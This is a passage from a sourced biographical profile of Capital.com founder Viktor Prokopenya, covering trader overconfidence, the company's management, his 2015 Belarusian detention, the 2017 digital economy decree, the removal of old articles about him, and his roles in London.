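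Since past wins did not predict future ones, the winners had no good reason for their confidence. In some of the appendix's tests, returns were very slightly worse after a winning week. The paper concludes that the traders were probably mistaking luck for skill. Novices reacted most strongly, which fits this explanation, because beginners have the most to learn about their own ability and so may read more into each result. The data cannot rule out simpler motives, such as the excitement of winning, since they record what people traded and not what they believed. Under either explanation, a broker's client ends up with more money at risk after a win that did not predict another.

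### Can a broker teach people to trade less?

Capital.com reported that its clients closed 73.8% of gold trades in 2025 within an hour and 95.9% within a day. People who trade this often get a lot of the feedback that Ben-David and colleagues found misleading, and they pay the spread on every trade. But the figures don't show that these clients had the bias in the study, which measured weekly reactions, and some of the quick closures will have been sensible stop-losses or profit-taking.

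Prokopenya presents education as the answer. On Capital.com's website, he writes that "anyone can trade if they are given the right tools", and points to the company's free lessons, videos and training app. The company has also pledged money to Oxford for financial literacy research. His own study makes the claim hard to accept as it stands, at least if "can trade" means "can make money". Practice alone doesn't seem to help much either. A study summarised in Bayes Business School's *What do retail FX traders learn* found no sign that currency traders became more skilled with experience, and their average results got slightly worse.

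Lessons could still teach people to lose less, by using less leverage or setting stop-losses. But the broker earns more when clients trade more, as Chmiel points out. Rupert Osborne, who runs the British company, says that Capital.com "does not aim to stimulate trading frequency". This makes some commercial sense, because a client who loses everything in a month pays no more spreads. However, that only gives the broker a reason to keep clients trading longer, and it may earn more from a client who loses slowly over several years than from one who learns to stop trading.

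The company's preferred measure of progress is the share of positions opened with a stop-loss. It barely moved between 2024 and 2025, from 22.0% to 22.6%, then reached 26.6% in the second quarter of 2026. That is a real rise, but nearly three quarters of positions still had no stop-loss about nine years after the company introduced software to encourage better habits. A more convincing test, which Capital.com has enough clients to run easily, would be to give a new tool to a random half of clients and publish the effect on their losses.

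### Who owns it and who runs it

Prokopenya's title at Capital.com is founder. He controls it through VP Capital, which became its sole owner when it bought out Larnabel in 2021. A sole owner can choose the directors and set the group's broad direction, but each licensed company has its own managers who answer to its regulator.

Professional managers have run the business for most of its history, including Gowan in its early years. The last group chief executive resigned in November 2024, and day-to-day management passed to four regional chief executives: Osborne in Britain, Christoforos Soutzis in Europe, Tarik Chebib in the Middle East and Campbell MacPherson in Australia. In the first half of that year, the company had appointed three of them to run their local companies, so the regional structure was largely in place before the resignation. Osborne, Soutzis and Chebib were still in their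 posts in 2026.

By then there were more than four. Travis Robson became chief executive for South Africa in August 2025, before the company had a licence there, and Samwel Kiraka took charge in Kenya. The regions are less independent than the titles suggest. The British company, for example, now has about 30 employees and relies on the group's service company for much of its work.

Prokopenya still takes a public part in some senior appointments. In August 2026 the group hired Mamoon Sbeih, a former regional president of the public affairs firm APCO, to lead its strategy, government relations and communications. Prokopenya made the company's statement on the appointment, saying it needed Sbeih's experience as it entered new markets.

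## Why did he move from Minsk to London, and what does he do there now?

Prokopenya probably moved to London in stages between 2016 and the end of 2017. He had spent almost nine months in custody in Belarus in a criminal case that the authorities later dropped without a trial. But by 2017 he was helping to rewrite the country's technology laws, and his business there lasted into the 2020s.

### The 2015 case

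Belarusian police arrested Prokopenya on 3 April 2015. The authorities accused him of earning $650,000 from unregistered business activity, which he denied, and they dropped all charges early the next year. *Belarus Tries To Milk its Technology "Oligarchs"?* (2015), a summary of an article in the online journal Belarus Digest, dates the alleged activity to 2005–2008. Viaden was moving from client work to its own products in those years, but none of these accounts identifies the business that investigators had in mind, and they disagree on whether the $650,000 was revenue or profit.

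Because investigators alleged an organised group, he faced up to seven years in prison and the confiscation of his property, according to *Belarus bitcoin decree lobbyist seeks to remove uncomfy truth from web* by Belsat, a Belarusian-language television channel based in Poland. Others in the industry defended him, and at the end of April the British ambassador, Bruce Bucknell, called the case a "disastrous sign". Belarus Digest made a similar point about the whole industry. A software company's main asset is its staff, so it can leave a country much more easily than a factory can.

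Prokopenya left Detention Facility No. 1 in Minsk on 22 December after pledging in writing to remain available to investigators. The investigators reported that he had fully reimbursed the state for the alleged damage, though it is unclear how much he paid. According to Euroradio's *Information about Viktar Prakapenya’s detention in 2015 appears on Wikipedia*, the authorities dropped the charges two months later and a decree by Lukashenko closed the case.

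The exact legal ground is harder to establish, but another case from the same months suggests one. In August 2015, police detained Uladzimir Berazhkou, the former head of the Dynama Minsk hockey club, and accused him of misappropriating the club's money. Euroradio's *Lukashenka saves Berazhkou from further prosecution* reports that he repaid the losses and prosecutors dropped the case with the president's consent. They used Article 88-1 of the Criminal Code, which exempts people from prosecution if they voluntarily compensate for the damage. Prokopenya's case followed the same sequence, so the same article is the likely ground, but no source links it to his case.

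If that is right, the case ended without a conviction or an acquittal. No court tested the evidence, and the payment doesn't show whether the allegation was true, because an innocent man in custody and facing seven years in prison would also have a strong reason to pay.

### Lukashenko's visit

On 13 March 2017, less than fifteen months after Prokopenya's release, Lukashenko visited exp(capital) and Banuba in Minsk. Mikhail Gutseriev, whose family's fund was VP Capital's partner, also attended. They discussed why so few Belarusian companies made their own products, and the president promised new legislation.

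This return to favour came partly because Lukashenko was unhappy with the existing High Technologies Park. Red Herring, an American technology magazine, reported that he had dismissed its founding head, Valery Tsepkalo, only days before the visit. Boltochko (2018), a Minsk researcher, describes the complaints in *Digitale Revolution in Belarus*, a German-language analysis. The government suspected the Park's companies of hiding income, and they kept much of their money abroad. Two of them, EPAM and Game Stream, produced around 80% of the Park's revenue, and their success had done little for the rest of the economy.

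Prokopenya could thus offer Lukashenko a new plan when the president wanted one, and he had a partner on good terms with him. Boltochko writes that Prokopenya received a "blank cheque" to reform the industry after his release, but that some details of the 2015 case remain unknown. There is no direct evidence that the release and the "blank cheque" were part of one bargain.

### Who wrote the digital economy decree

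Lukashenko signed Decree No. 8, "On the Development of the Digital Economy", in December 2017, and most of it took effect the following March. Accounts of its origins differ. The unsigned, promotional *Decree on Digital Economy Media Kit* (2019) says the whole IT community contributed, managed by the Park's new head, Vsevolod Yanchevsky. Boltochko calls the decree a private initiative by a small circle. In this account, Prokopenya paid for the experts who worked on the text, Gutseriev's backing sped it through the government, and Yanchevsky mostly did not interfere.

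Boltochko does not give a source for the funding, but the analysis is independent and the media kit probably isn't. The kit gives "special mention" to two articles defending the decree by VP Capital's managing director, Nikolai Markovnik, and takes several of its congratulatory comments from Prokopenya's Facebook page. Many companies may well have sent in suggestions while a few people decided which to use.

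### What the decree changed

For software companies, the decree's most valuable change was probably extending the Park's tax regime, which was due to expire in 2020, to 2049. Member companies pay no profit tax and generally no VAT, and instead give 1% of their revenue to the Park's administration. Their employees pay income tax at 9% instead of the usual 13%. Social security contributions are based on the average national wage, not the actual salary, so for a programmer who earns four times the average, the employer pays only about a quarter of the normal contribution.

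Most of these benefits already existed. The new ones were meant for companies that sell their own products, the kind of business Prokopenya had been arguing for. Such companies have to advertise to find users. According to the media kit, a Belarusian firm that bought $100 of advertising from Google or Facebook had to pay another $20 in VAT and $15 in tax on the foreign company's profit, while a foreign competitor paid only the $100. The decree removed both charges for the Park's members.

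It also opened the Park to more kinds of business, including artificial intelligence, driverless vehicles and professional video gaming. Investors could use contracts familiar from English law, such as loans that convert into shares. Foreign specialists no longer needed work permits.

The cryptocurrency rules were more unusual. They let individuals mine, buy, sell, give away and bequeath digital tokens, with no tax on the proceeds until 2023. Companies outside the Park could issue and trade tokens only through its members, which could also run exchanges. Boltochko says people could exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other tokens but could not buy goods with it. Prokopenya had a direct interest in these rules because they made Currency.com possible.

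Boltochko thought the decree had gone too far in this area. Its promoters had overridden many of the National Bank's objections, although the bank would have to deal with the consequences if people moved their savings from roubles into cryptocurrency. The economist Sergei Chaly warned that a privileged software industry would crowd out the rest of the economy. Markovnik answered that special treatment for technology had worked in Ireland.

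The Park gained 46 companies in March 2018 alone. But Boltochko advised caution about this growth because the Park had widened its list of permitted activities and relaxed its informal entry requirements at the same time.

Days before the signing, Mikalai Halka raised a more basic objection in *IT In Country With Cryptophilous Economy* (2017), an opinion piece on the opposition news site Charter 97. He mocked Prokopenya for greeting the draft with three hurrahs and argued that Belarus already had plenty of good laws on paper, but that the officials who applied them often cancelled their effect. Tax breaks and English-style contracts would not have prevented Prokopenya's arrest in 2015, and they did not protect the industry from what happened in 2020.

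### Criticism of the authorities

Prokopenya soon used his new standing to criticise the government. In 2018 he opposed its decision to block Charter 97, the site that had published Halka's piece, and asked it to release journalists from TUT.BY, BelaPAN and other outlets. He also lobbied the state to admit five times as many students to IT courses, but by June 2019 admissions had risen only about one and a half times. The authorities also rejected his proposal to spend $15 million from the Park's fund on IT education. His influence seems to have been greatest where his aims already matched the president's.

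In the spring of 2020 he criticised the authorities for ignoring the coronavirus, and gave $100,000 to fight it. He broke with them more sharply that August, when police beat and detained people protesting against the official result of the presidential election. He condemned the violence, and Currency.com pledged another $100,000 to help the victims. He and about 300 other technology executives threatened to move their companies abroad unless the authorities stopped the violence and held a new election.

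The authorities did neither. VP Capital offered its employees transfers to foreign offices, and in September Currency.com announced an office in Vilnius, in neighbouring Lithuania. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Prokopenya gave $1 million to Ukrainian relief, and Currency.com dropped its Russian clients. VP Capital's later sales ended his business in Belarus.

### When he moved, and where Cyprus comes in

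Biographical entries say that Prokopenya moved to London after his release but do not give a year. Susloparov still described him as a resident of Belarus in a profile that gives his age as 33 and mentions Lukashenko's visit. If the age is right, the profile dates from between March and July 2017. It says that he had spent long periods in London and Cyprus but had not left to escape Belarusian taxes. That December, Charter 97 published Halka's remark that Prokopenya "lives and works in London".

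These accounts come from an admirer and a critic, who each had a reason to stress one of the two cities he divided his life between. The entries that mention his British citizenship cite a dev.by article from February 2023. Britain normally requires five years of residence before naturalisation, so if he followed the normal route, he was living there by early 2018 at the latest.

None of these accounts quotes him on why he left. The detention is an obvious reason, especially since one man's decree had ended the case. But he kept investing in Minsk, and London also suited a broker that needed a British licence and experienced staff. Capital.com opened a large headquarters in St James's, central London, in 2023.

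Cyprus was mainly a base for his companies. Capital.com has an office in Limassol as well as its Cypriot licence, and Red Herring called VP Capital "Cyprus-based" in 2017. The long stays that Susloparov mentions fit this work, and there is no good evidence that Cyprus was ever his main home.

### dev.by and the deleted articles

In 2017, the year of the decree, VP Capital invested $500,000 in dev.by, which was reporting on the draft that year and publishing Markovnik's replies to the draft's critics. Dev.by was also the source of the media kit's claim that exp(capital) earned 5.6 times as much per employee as the average company in the Park. In 2021, VP Capital invested another $500,000 in a joint education project with dev.by's parent company.

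Because of these investments, dev.by's articles about VP Capital's sales are not fully independent, though that doesn't make its reports false. The articles are more useful for facts that others can check, such as a company's removal from the state register, than for judgements of how well his investments did. Dev.by's journalists were not allied with the government. The authorities detained its editor-in-chief in 2020, after which the team moved to Ukraine, and its director in 2022.

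In 2017, several news outlets removed old articles about Prokopenya's detention, the charges (by then dropped) and the money he had paid. The outlets told Euroradio that he or his representatives had asked them to do so. Belsat reports that his public relations team made the requests because the articles were leading foreign partners to ask questions, and that his representatives paid for the removal in some cases.

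The dispute became public that December, but Euroradio dates the deletions to about six months earlier. He was negotiating to buy Sberbank's Ukrainian business at roughly that time. Someone buying a bank can expect questions about any criminal case, so the bid may have been one reason for the requests, though neither outlet suggests this.

His side replied that his legal advisers had asked for corrections to articles containing inaccurate information. That would be reasonable, particularly if an article reported the charges but not that the authorities had dropped them. But an editor can fix that by adding a sentence about the outcome, while deleting the article also removes whatever was accurate in it. The ethics commission of the Belarusian Association of Journalists took the stricter view that editors should not remove or alter old articles for the convenience of officials or private individuals.

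The removals did not work very well. Euroradio reports that an account of the detention soon appeared on Wikipedia in Russian and English, and that the English version also mentioned the accusation that he was trying to whitewash his past. He defended detained journalists the following year.

### Leeds, the Natural History Museum and Oxford

In London, Prokopenya works mainly as the founder and owner of Capital.com, but he has also taken on several public roles. He has been a visiting professor of practice at the University of Leeds since September 2023. Universities generally give this title to people with professional experience rather than an academic career, though he does have a doctorate and a published paper. Leeds University Business School's *Viktor Prokopenya appointed as a Visiting Professor of Practice* gives his field as innovation and entrepreneurship and reports that he and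 his family had decided to live in Britain and base their business there. He and his wife, Nadya, also run a charitable foundation that supports children's education, deprived families and young women.

Biographical entries report that Prokopenya became a trustee of the Natural History Museum in London in 2026, for a four-year term, and cite the museum's annual report. The museum's online list of members, *The Board of Trustees*, did not include him in April 2026, so he may have joined later in the year. The entries describe him as a "co-opted" trustee, which means that the board chose him itself, while the prime minister appoints some of the others. The trustees oversee the museum's management, and several of them come from business.

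The connection with Oxford is through Capital.com, which gave £1.5 million to fund a five-year programme on financial literacy that the university's Saïd Business School announced in August 2025. The company describes the programme as a response to widespread financial illiteracy in its announcement, *Campaign to improve financial literacy receives £1.5m boost with Capital.com gift*. Shumiao Ouyang, who studies how to steer consumers towards better financial decisions, and Pinar Ozcan lead the new research laboratory, according to WealthBriefing's *Oxford Business School Launches Financial Literacy Programme* (2025).

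Part of the research is about Capital.com's own business. University of Oxford's *Research Fellow*, a job advertisement, offers a researcher direct work with the company and its unpublished data on how people make decisions when they trade online. Academics rarely get such data from a broker, and it could help show which warnings or lessons reduce clients' losses. But because Capital.com is both the donor and the supplier of the data, the results will be more convincing if the researchers are free to publish findings the company dislikes.
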